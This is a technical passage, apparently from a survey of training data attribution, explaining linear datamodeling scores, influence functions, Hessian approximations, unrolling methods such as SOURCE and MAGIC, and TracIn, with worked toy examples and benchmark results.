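A high LDS over random subsets doesn't guarantee that the top ten examples are right. Suppose effects add up, ten of 50,000 images each shift the query's output by 10 units, and each of the others shifts it by 1 unit up or down. Across random halves, each image contributes to the variance in proportion to its squared effect, so the ten contribute 10 × 10² = 1,000 and the rest contribute 49,990. A method that scored the ten at zero and all the others perfectly would have a correlation of √(49,990 / 50,990), or about 0.99, while one that found those ten and scored everything else at zero would get less than 0.15.

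A method can also have a low LDS even though it identifies the top examples well. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that a single outlier may spoil the LDS. If one unimportant image has an enormous positive score, the method ranks every subset that contains it above every subset that does not. This would cut an otherwise perfect LDS from 1 to about 0.5 but put only one wrong image in the top ten.

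Real methods don't usually fail in such extreme ways. *LoRIF* compared the LDS with a "tail-patch" test, which trains GPT-2 small for one extra step on a query's top-ranked examples and measures how much the probability of the query's text rises. Methods with a higher LDS generally did better on this test too. Representation similarity fit this pattern least, so the two measures may agree mainly for gradient-based methods.

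A small difference in LDS may still be weak evidence of which method better identifies the most influential examples. LoRIF had a higher LDS than LoGRA, but removing its top 128 text blocks raised perplexity by 0.87, compared with 0.90 for LoGRA's. With only ten queries, that difference was well within the margin of error. LoRIF showed a clear advantage when top-ranked data was removed only in the experiment that removed a quarter of the training data.

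### The dattri benchmark

Because retraining is so expensive, it helps to share the retrained models. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, released a software library with a benchmark and the trained models behind it. They compared four families of methods: influence functions, gradient comparison (TracIn and two simpler versions), representer points, which combine similarity in the last layer with a gradient term, and TRAK. The benchmark has six settings:

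| Model | Data | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST digits | leave-one-out, LDS, wrong labels |
| Small neural network | MNIST digits | leave-one-out, LDS, wrong labels |
| ResNet-9 image network | two classes of CIFAR-10 | LDS |
| ResNet-9 image network | all ten classes of CIFAR-10 | wrong labels |
| Music Transformer | piano music | LDS |
| NanoGPT, a small language model | Shakespeare | LDS |

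The training sets have at most 5,000 examples. For each MNIST model, the benchmark includes 5,000 leave-one-out models, one per training image. Each setting also has 100 models trained on random halves of the data. Methods can use the first 50 to compute their scores, and the other 50 are used to calculate the LDS.

With logistic regression, every method did better than chance on both retraining tests. With the small neural network, none did well on leave-one-out correlation and most had a much lower LDS, with TRAK scoring highest. The leave-one-out result is hard to interpret because, with only one run per removed image, noise could hide accurate scores. The larger settings compare the methods' time and memory use more than their accuracy, since the library's influence functions ran out of time or memory.

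### Sensitivity to settings

Deng, Li and colleagues tuned the methods only lightly, mainly to avoid numerical instability. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used the same library to test how much hyperparameters matter. They varied the hyperparameters of influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGRA on digits, photographs and text, and calculated each LDS from 50 retrained models.

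Influence functions add a constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the curvature matrix so that the matrix can be inverted reliably. In one test, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS, a difference that could easily reverse the order of two methods in a benchmark.

Another setting is the projection size, the number of values to which a method compresses each gradient. Larger projections keep more information, but Park and colleagues had found that increasing the size could lower TRAK's LDS. Wang and colleagues traced this to too little damping. TRAK did badly with 8,192 values and low damping, but with suitable damping the larger projections gave better results than smaller ones, so tuning projection size and damping one at a time can lead to the wrong choice.

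The LDS also depends on how long the model has trained before the method computes its scores. Five passes through the data worked best for the small network on digits but poorly for the photographs. More training sometimes lowered the LDS, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why.

Engineers usually tune a model by checking its accuracy on held-out data, which takes little compute. Tuning an attribution method by its LDS requires a collection of retrained models. The same collection can be used for every setting tried, but the best settings differ between datasets and models, so a new task needs a new collection. Anyone with enough compute to retrain a large model many times would have less need to approximate the effects of retraining.

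Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the damping without retraining. Let g be the gradient of the query's output and F an approximation to the curvature, computed from the training examples' gradients. For a damping value δ and the identity matrix I, define

tₖ = gᵀ(F + δI)⁻ᵏFg, for k = 1, 2 and 3

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃)

The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the damping is much larger than the curvature in every direction, so that the differences between directions no longer matter. It is low when the damping is small and the curvature varies widely. The procedure calculates ξ for a set of queries and picks the damping value that brings the average ξ closest to 0.5.

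Wang and colleagues derived a condition under which more damping still improves a Pearson version of the LDS. The condition compares ξ with a quantity that requires retraining to calculate, so they replaced that quantity with a fixed threshold. They chose 0.5 because it worked, and 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

Wang and colleagues tested the procedure in six settings, from logistic regression on digits to the Music Transformer, using TRAK and a form of influence function. It generally gave a much better LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. Setting the damping at a fixed percentile of the curvature values did not work consistently. The procedure doesn't help choose the projection size or the length of training. It was also judged only by the LDS, so it may not choose the best damping for finding the top few examples.

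## Influence functions: the effect of reweighting one example

Influence functions estimate leave-one-out effects without retraining. The method computes how fast the trained parameters would change as one training example's weight begins to change. It then extrapolates at that rate to a weight of zero, which is the same as removing the example.

### Deriving the formula

Let training example m have weight w, so that training minimizes

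F(θ, w) = w × (loss on m) + (sum of the losses on the other examples)

The weight w is 1 in ordinary training and 0 when the example is removed. Let θ(w) be the parameters that minimize F at weight w, gₘ the gradient of the loss on example m, and g_q the gradient of the loss on the query.

1. At a minimum the gradient of F is zero, so w·gₘ plus the sum of the other gradients equals zero at θ(w).
2. This remains true as w changes, so the left-hand side has a zero rate of change. It varies in two ways: gₘ counts for more, and the parameters move, which alters every gradient. At w = 1 the two must cancel, so gₘ + H·(dθ/dw) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves.
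3. Solving for the movement gives dθ/dw = −H⁻¹gₘ.
4. The query's loss depends on w only through the parameters. By the chain rule, its rate of change is g_qᵀ(dθ/dw) = −g_qᵀH⁻¹gₘ.
5. Removing the example lowers w by 1, so the predicted change in the query's loss is the negative of this rate:

score = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ gₘ

The score is the query gradient g_q times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. It is positive if giving the example more weight lowers the query loss. Many papers use the average training loss instead of the sum, which multiplies every score by the same constant and doesn't change the ranking. For a different output function, such as a logit, that function's gradient replaces g_q.

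Step 1 assumes that training has reached a minimum, and step 2 assumes that the losses have second derivatives. Step 3 needs an invertible Hessian, which a strictly convex loss has if it curves upwards in every direction. Strict convexity also ensures that there is only one minimum to follow. Step 5 extends a straight line from w = 1 to w = 0, which is reliable only if removing the example barely changes the model. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the conditions of the first three steps, but deep networks generally do not.

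The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training set constrains the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the other examples' "resistance" to a removal. Where the curvature is high, one example has little effect because moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on other examples. One example can have more effect where the curvature is low, since the parameters can move further before that loss rises much. This helps explain why four children could have so much influence on the hospital model, since hardly any other patients constrained what it learned about children.

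Koh and Liang removed this factor from the calculation for a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. For a query image of a 7, every training image of a 7 then appeared helpful and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative. In the full calculation, many of the harmful images were 7s.

### The three points again

In the toy example, the second derivative of each point's loss is x², so H = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The gradients at θ = 2 are +1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for the query Q. A's score is therefore (−1) × (1/6) × 1 = −0.167.

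| Point removed | Predicted change in θ | True change in θ | Influence score | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | +0.167 | +0.2 | −0.167 | −0.18 |
| B (1, 3) | −0.167 | −0.2 | +0.167 | +0.22 |
| C (2, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predicted changes have the right signs but are too small, mainly because the formula keeps the Hessian at 6. A contributes 1 of that 6, so removing it leaves 5, and the same gradient moves the slope by 1/5 instead of 1/6. The same applies to B. If h is an example's share of the Hessian, dividing the predicted change by 1 − h corrects it. For A, h is 1/6, and (1/6) / (5/6) = 1/5.

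A smaller gap remains because Q's loss is itself curved. For a movement of 0.2, a straight-line prediction gives effects of −0.2 and +0.2. Adding 0.02, which is half the square of the movement, gives the true values of −0.18 and +0.22.

C has the largest share of the curvature, 4/6, but this doesn't matter while its gradient is zero. If C's label were 4.3, the fitted slope would be 2.1, and removing C would bring it back to 2.0. The influence function would predict a change of 0.033, a third of the true change.

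In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) applied this correction to larger models. They compared the predicted and actual effects of removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, using logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled scores followed them closely. On one dataset, which had 2,048 features and only 1,800 training examples, ordinary influence functions became accurate only with a strong penalty on large weights.

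The number of examples matters because, in linear regression, the shares of curvature add up to the number of parameters, so the average share is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For a fixed number of parameters, this average shrinks towards zero as data accumulates. This fits the classical result, cited in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026), that leave-one-out estimates converge to influence functions as the dataset grows.

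Rescaling corrects for the curvature each example removes on its own, but not for the curvature a group removes together. Removing both A and C leaves one sixth of the curvature and moves the slope from 2 to 3, but the rescaled predictions for A and C add up to a change of only 0.2. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that this error is small when different examples mostly affect different directions in parameter space, as they tend to in models with many parameters. The toy model is an especially hard case because it has only one parameter, so all examples affect the same direction.

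### What Koh and Liang showed in 2017

Koh and Liang checked the formula against retraining, using logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits. For a misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, as they did for other test images. The conditions were favourable for the formula, with a convex loss and about seven training images per parameter.

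Koh and Liang also trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the digits. After 500,000 steps it had still not reached a minimum, and its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions. The predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential training images nevertheless had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. However, they retrained for 30,000 steps starting from the parameters they already had. This kept the new models close to the original and avoided much of the variation between independent runs, so the result doesn't show that influence functions can predict the effect of retraining from scratch.

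Another experiment used a support vector machine, which violates the assumption in step 2. This classifier tries to keep the classes separated by a margin, and its loss has two straight pieces that meet at a kink. The second derivative doesn't show how close an example is to the kink, so the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removal. Koh and Liang replaced the kink with a tight curve for the influence calculation only, and the predictions then had a correlation of 0.95 with the original model's actual changes.

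Influence functions can also help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails in a spam dataset. They used each email as its own query, which gives the score gₘᵀH⁻¹gₘ. This score estimates how much worse the model would do on the email if it had not trained on it. A simulated reviewer who checked the highest-scoring emails first repaired the dataset faster than one who started with the highest training losses or checked at random. The result held over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels. Random flips are probably easier to find than natural errors, which often occur in ambiguous cases.

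The same derivation also gives the effect of changing an example. If a change turns the training gradient from g into g′, the predicted change in the query's loss is −g_qᵀH⁻¹(g′ − g). In the toy data, raising C's label by 0.3 changes C's gradient from 0 to −0.6. The formula predicts that Q's loss falls by 0.1, and the true fall is about 0.095.

Koh and Liang used this version to attack their dog-versus-fish classifier, which had 1,800 training images. They made changes to training images that were too small for a person to notice, then retrained the final layer. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, changing one training image was enough to flip the prediction. Changing two was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one.

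### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A network with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Two shortcuts make the calculation practical. First, s = H⁻¹g_q is the same for every training example, so we compute it once per query and multiply it by each example's gradient to get that example's score. Second, software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without writing out the Hessian, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

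A network's Hessian often has directions with almost no curvature, where the inverse becomes enormous, and some with negative curvature. **Damping** adds a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal, which changes H⁻¹ to (H + λI)⁻¹. In a direction with curvature σ, the multiplier changes from 1/σ to 1/(σ + λ). With λ = 0.01, a direction with curvature 100 is barely affected, while the multiplier for curvature 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to about 99. In the toy example, damping of 1 reduces the scores of A and B from ±0.167 to ±0.143 but can't change their order, because there is only one direction. With many directions, damping can reorder the examples because it changes the relative weight of each direction.

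Many implementations also replace the Hessian with the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN), which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but leaves out the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. For the usual losses, the GGN has no negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible. The omitted part shrinks as the model fits its training examples better.

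**Conjugate gradient** replaces the inversion with a search for the vector s that minimizes ½sᵀHs − g_qᵀs, because the minimum is at s = H⁻¹g_q. Each iteration multiplies the Hessian by one vector, which requires a pass through the training set. A full solution takes as many iterations as there are parameters, though far fewer often give a good approximation. The method works poorly when each iteration uses a small random sample of the data instead of the full training set.

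**LiSSA**, Koh and Liang's faster alternative, uses the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which holds for numbers between 0 and 2 and has an equivalent for matrices. In the toy example, H = 6 is too large, so we multiply it by 0.1 to get 0.6. The series 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … then approaches 1.667, and multiplying that by 0.1 gives 1/6. For a network, each new term can use the Hessian of a few randomly chosen examples. On the digits, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten repeats of 5,000 iterations, with one example per iteration.

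The series converges slowly in directions of low curvature. With the same scaling, the terms for a direction with curvature 0.01 shrink by only 0.1% at a time, so thousands of them matter. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that stopping the series early acts much like extra damping of about 1/(αJ), where α is the scaling factor and J is the number of terms.

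**K-FAC and EK-FAC** replace the matrix with one that is easy to invert. They start from the GGN and ignore the curvature that links different layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block alone has a trillion entries.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the fact that the gradient for each weight is the weight's input multiplied by an error signal at its output. The exact block averages products of these two quantities over the examples. K-FAC averages the part from the inputs and the part from the error signals separately, then combines them. This replaces the block's trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each, which computers can invert separately.

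K-FAC's shortcut is exact if inputs and error signals are independent, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose a weight's input is 2 for half the examples and 0 for the rest, and the error signal is 0 for the first half and 2 for the rest. The gradient is zero for every example, so the true average of its square is zero. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared error signal, also 2, and gets 4.

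EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps the same directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one. In the one-weight example, this gives the correct value of zero. In a full layer, the directions may be wrong, which EK-FAC can't correct. It has still made influence functions usable on language models with tens of billions of parameters.

### Which approximation costs accuracy

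*Better Hessians Matter* measures how much worse each of these simplifications makes the influence estimates. It uses small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, each only 8 × 8 pixels, so that the exact Hessian can also be computed. The experiments vary the length of training and the number and width of the layers. For each setting, the paper retrains about 5,000 models, 50 for each of 100 random halves of the data, to calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

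More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian scored about the same as the GGN or slightly higher. Next came the GGN with separate layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. For a network with eight layers, the table shows how much of the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC comes from each of the four steps.

| Simplification | 10 passes through the data | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
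|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The negative entry means the LDS rose slightly at that step. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the GGN causes most of the drop in LDS, as expected while the model still makes large errors on its training data. After 1,000 passes, ignoring the links between layers accounts for the largest share of the drop, but the total drop is smaller because the methods' scores are close together by then.

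In the paper's summary, the researchers put most of the blame on the last step, from EK-FAC to K-FAC. This step caused 58% of the error in the curvature itself after 100 passes, but only 24% of the loss in LDS. How closely an approximation matches the Hessian can therefore be a poor guide to how much it harms the scores. The researchers inverted the matrices by discarding directions with curvature below 0.0001 and did not test other cut-offs. Networks this small also may not represent larger ones.

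*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* improves on EK-FAC while keeping its speed. Its algorithm, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate of s and multiplies it by the GGN. The product would equal g_q if the estimate were correct. ASTRA multiplies the difference between the product and g_q by the EK-FAC inverse, uses the result to correct s, and repeats.

In the toy example, suppose a method takes the curvature to be 5 instead of 6. Its first estimate of s for Q is −1/5 = −0.2. Multiplying this by the true curvature gives −1.2, which misses the target of −1 by −0.2. Dividing this error by 5 and subtracting the result from the estimate gives −0.16, and the next two rounds give −0.168 and −0.1664. The estimates converge to the exact value, −1/6, even though every correction still uses a curvature of 5.

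The researchers tested ASTRA on two regression tasks and on handwritten digits, clothing images, CIFAR-10 photographs and Wikipedia text, with 100 queries for each. ASTRA usually converged within 200 iterations, while the plain series often needed thousands. Its influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often about 0.6 when averaged over several trained models. The largest gain came on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where the averaged LDS was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. EK-FAC makes further assumptions for convolutional layers, including that the error signals at different positions in an image are uncorrelated.

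Much of the benefit came from low-curvature directions, where the plain series converges last. When the researchers kept only the high-curvature directions, the LDS fell. This can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that more damping, which suppresses low-curvature directions, could triple the LDS, if those directions contain useful information that a rough curvature estimate can easily obscure with noise. The right amount of damping would then depend on how accurately a method estimates the curvature.

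### Following the training run

Even an exact inverse Hessian describes how a minimum would move, and a network may have stopped training well before reaching one. Unrolling drops the assumption of a minimum. It treats training as a long chain of updates and applies the chain rule to all of them. Let d be the derivative of the current parameters with respect to example m's weight. For plain gradient descent with step size η, each update changes it to

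d ← (I − ηH)d − ηgₘ

with the Hessian and gradient taken at the current parameters. The last term is the example's direct push in this step. The first carries forward its earlier pushes, which later training partly undoes. If training uses small batches, the direct push occurs only in steps whose batch contains the example.

The next table shows this calculation for the toy model, starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The scores have the usual sign.

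| Training steps | θ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | +0.18 | +0.54 | +1.44 |
| 3 | 1.87 | −0.07 | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| 5 | 1.98 | −0.14 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −0.17 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| Influence function | 2 | −0.167 | +0.167 | 0 |

After one step, all three points have raised the slope from zero towards 3, the slope that fits Q, so all of them help, and C helps most. As the slope settles, A becomes harmful and C's contribution shrinks. After ten steps, the scores agree with the influence function. The influence function would not measure the points' effects on a model that stopped after one step. The unrolled scores are also only linear estimates: leaving C out of the one-step run would raise Q's loss by 1.76, while the estimate is 1.44.

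**SOURCE.** Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every step, which was long impractical for large networks. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, introduced SOURCE, which needs only a few saved copies of the model. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient, curvature and step size as constant within each. The many updates in a segment then collapse into one formula. In a direction with curvature σ, K steps of size η multiply the training gradient by

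(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

up to a constant factor. For high curvature this is close to 1/σ, as in an influence function. For low curvature it is close to ηK, because training did not last long enough to move the parameters further in that direction. The damped multiplier 1/(σ + λ) has nearly the same shape if λ = 1/(ηK). Damping thus has an interpretation beyond numerical convenience: it stands for limited training time, and shorter training calls for more of it.

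Later segments multiply the effects of earlier ones by e^(−ηKσ), so those effects fade quickly in high-curvature directions and persist in low-curvature ones. SOURCE can therefore handle models that train on one dataset and then on another, whereas an ordinary influence function cannot represent the order.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on tables, images and text, using up to six saved copies of each model. They retrained at least five times on each of 100 random halves of the data. With scores from a single model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than EK-FAC influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and similarity of representations on every task they reported in the main comparison. With scores averaged over ten models, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearest for models trained for only three passes through partly mislabelled data, and for models trained in two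 stages when the task was to attribute predictions to first-stage examples. In these settings, SOURCE with one model typically did better than the other methods with ten.

The accuracy of these estimates also depends on the training algorithm. Many unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern networks use AdamW, which scales each parameter's step by running averages of past gradients. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the true effect of leaving an example out of one update while keeping the rest of the run the same. For GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, accounting for AdamW raised the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at one learning rate. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the update. In a small network trained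 on digits, the corrected method reached a correlation of 0.79 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.21 at a rate 100 times higher.

**MAGIC.** *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to every training example's weight, without approximating the training run. It fixes the seed, and with it the order of the data, so that the same example weights always produce the same model. It then works backwards from the final loss through each update, including the running averages that an optimizer such as Adam keeps, and adds up each example's contributions. The toy table shows the same kind of number for one starting point and one sequence of steps.

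MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but it only approximates the effect of removing examples, because it extrapolates linearly from weight 1 to weight 0. The derivative is also specific to one training run. MAGIC therefore estimates how this particular model would have differed if some examples had been given zero weight and everything else had stayed the same, whereas most earlier methods are meant to estimate the average over new runs.

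To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained with the same random choices. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because its linear approximation becomes less accurate further from the original weights.

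These scores aren't comparable with ASTRA's 0.6 on the same type of network, because the ASTRA test removed half of the data and averaged over random seeds, while the MAGIC test made a small change and held the seed fixed. Fixing the seed removes the noise that limits any method's score, but it also favors methods that predict the peculiarities of one run, which TRAK and EK-FAC were not designed to do. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-run predictions over many seeds would also predict the average result across runs, but would require repeating the calculation for each seed.

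A later test with ten seeds gave somewhat lower figures for images. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retrained ResNet-9 on 300 subsets and found that MAGIC had an average LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, MAGIC's LDS exceeded 0.99 at both removal levels. MAGIC requires a separate backward pass through the training run for each query.

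MAGIC also depends on training being smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes had to modify the procedure or start the attribution a few hundred steps into training, which leaves out the influence of the data used before that point.

Long runs from scratch are even harder. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps. As MAGIC worked backwards, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰ over the full run, and 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 with two seeds, which is close to chance for the 12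 subsets tested.

Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues applied it to four 100-step stretches before, during and after the model learned to solve a type of arithmetic problem excluded from its training data. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four stretches and at least 0.99 in three.

However, the scores for individual blocks of text were not consistent across runs. When the researchers changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the correlations between the new and old rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across kinds of data did repeat. Worked arithmetic examples and simple number facts made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. After eight passes through the data with all the worked examples removed, the model solved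 none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of data was removed at random.

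## Comparing the gradients of training and test examples

Influence functions and unrolling both account for how the rest of training responds to an example. A simpler method ignores that response and considers a single training step. If a model with learning rate η takes one step on a training example whose gradient is gₘ, its parameters move by −ηgₘ. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the approximate change in the query's loss:

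change in the query's loss ≈ −η × g_qᵀgₘ

The loss therefore falls by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. The learning rate is the same for every example, so the dot product is enough to rank them. A positive dot product means that training on the example lowers the loss.

In the three-point example, B and Q both have a gradient of −1 at θ = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that a step on B lowers Q's loss by 0.1. The step moves the slope to 2.1 and actually lowers the loss by 0.095. The estimate is less accurate for long steps. With a learning rate of 2, the formula predicts that Q's loss falls by 2, but a step on B would overshoot to a slope of 4 and leave the loss at 0.5, where it started.

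Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked the approximation on a digit classifier. For 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step had a Pearson correlation of 0.978. They used low learning rates and large batches to reduce noise, and the approximation is also more accurate for small steps. Li and colleagues found that as the step grew, the predicted ranking diverged from the true one when the output was the query's loss, but not when it was a logit. Their classifier's logits are linear in its parameters, so a linear prediction is exact for a step of any size.

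### What the dot product leaves out

A two-parameter model shows the effect of ignoring curvature. Suppose the Hessian is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so the training loss curves nine times as strongly along the first parameter as along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1). Training example D has gradient (3, 0), and E has gradient (0, 1).

| Score | D (3, 0) | E (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, g_qᵀgₘ | 3 | 1 |
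| Influence function, g_qᵀH⁻¹gₘ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Cosine of the gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 |

One extra step on D would help the query three times as much as one on E. But D moves only the parameter that the rest of the training data tightly constrains, so further training would undo most of the change. E moves the parameter that the other data constrains less, so the influence function gives it three times D's score. The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths, and it scores D and E equally because both of their gradients are at 45 degrees to the query's.

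Damping connects the dot product to the influence function. With damping λ, the scores are 3/(9 + λ) for D and 1/(1 + λ) for E, which are equal at λ = 3. Above that value D ranks first, and as λ grows the ranking approaches that of the dot product. Damping can represent limited training time, so the dot product corresponds to an influence function for training that stops almost immediately.

How much this matters in practice depends on the model and on how well a method estimates the curvature. In the clothing-image classifier that Li and colleagues studied, the one-step ranking was close to the ranking after five training steps but almost uncorrelated with the influence function's ranking. By contrast, in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that the dot product and the influence function ranked training examples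 similarly for text classifiers built on the language model BERT. They suggested that the Hessian might be unnecessary. However, they used only the top layers and scaled the Hessian down heavily so that LiSSA would converge. This scaling can act as extra damping and may have produced some of the agreement.

### TracIn: adding up the steps

Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn, which adds up a training example's contributions throughout training instead of looking only at the final model. In its ideal form, TracIn credits each example with the fall in the query's loss at every step that used that example. If each step uses one example, these credits add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

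Most training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's exact effect among its members. The dot products do add up, so TracIn uses them to give each member a share. Replaying every step would also take too much computation, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × g_qᵀgₘ at that checkpoint)

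The next table shows this formula's results for the three-point example, where training starts from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and a checkpoint before every step.

| Training steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.90 | +2.40 |
| 10 | −0.52 | +2.14 | +3.24 |
| 20 | −1.52 | +3.14 | +3.24 |
| Influence function | −0.167 | +0.167 | 0 |

TracIn gives C the highest score because C did the most to raise the slope from zero, although removing C would not change the final model. Unlike unrolling, TracIn counts every change to the slope in full, even if later steps undo it. The scores of A and B keep growing after the slope has practically stopped changing, because their gradients are nonzero but cancel out. One more step would put B ahead of C.

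TracIn therefore attributes the fall in the query's loss during training to individual examples, rather than estimating what would happen without an example. Pruthi and colleagues argue that this is better when the data contains near-copies, because TracIn credits each copy while leave-one-out may credit none.

"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tests TracIn on CIFAR-10 after giving 10% of the training images the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability. It ranks every training image by its TracIn score on itself, using only the network's last layer. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. A gradient's dot product with itself is its squared length, so the test shows that mislabelled images tend to have long gradients, but not whether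 TracIn finds the right examples for a particular query.

The choice of checkpoints also affects the scores. Late in training, the loss flattens and the gradients shrink. On the digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did.

### Why the same examples top many lists

The dot product equals the cosine times the lengths of both gradients. The query's gradient is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on the cosine times the length of the training gradient. If one training gradient is 50 times as long as another, it ranks higher whenever its cosine is above 0.02, even if the shorter one has a cosine of 1. Examples that the model fits badly, such as outliers and mislabeled examples, tend to have the longest gradients, so they can rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

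Influence functions have the same problem. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used them to list the five most helpful CIFAR-10 training images for each of 10,000 test images. The resulting 50,000 entries contained only 4,869 different images. On average, the model gave these images' labels a probability of just 0.511.

RelatIF scores an example's effect on the query relative to its effect on the whole model. One version divides the influence score by the length of the parameter change, H⁻¹gₘ. A second divides it by the square root of the example's influence on itself, which is equivalent to taking a cosine after correcting for curvature. For D and E, the first version gives a tie, as the plain cosine does, while the second still ranks E first, with a score of 1 to D's 1/3. On CIFAR-10, RelatIF's lists contained 26,430 different images on average, and the model gave their labels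 a mean probability of 0.928.

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class the model predicted for the query. Averaged over their experiments on images, text and tables, the success rate was 99.6% for the cosine similarity between gradients, 70.1% for their dot product and 37.2% for influence functions. They traced the failures to a few training examples with extremely large gradients.

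The cosine does well on this test partly because of how it is calculated. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that the gradient cosine is the cosine of the two inputs times the cosine of the two residuals. A residual is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the example's label and 0 for the others. If two examples share a label, their residuals have matching signs in every entry, so the cosine of the residuals can't be negative. With only two classes, that cosine is always +1 for the same label and −1 for different labels. A high score on this test makes an explanation look sensible, but it isn't evidence that the chosen example influenced the prediction. Influential examples can come from another class, like the dogs that helped a model recognise a fish.

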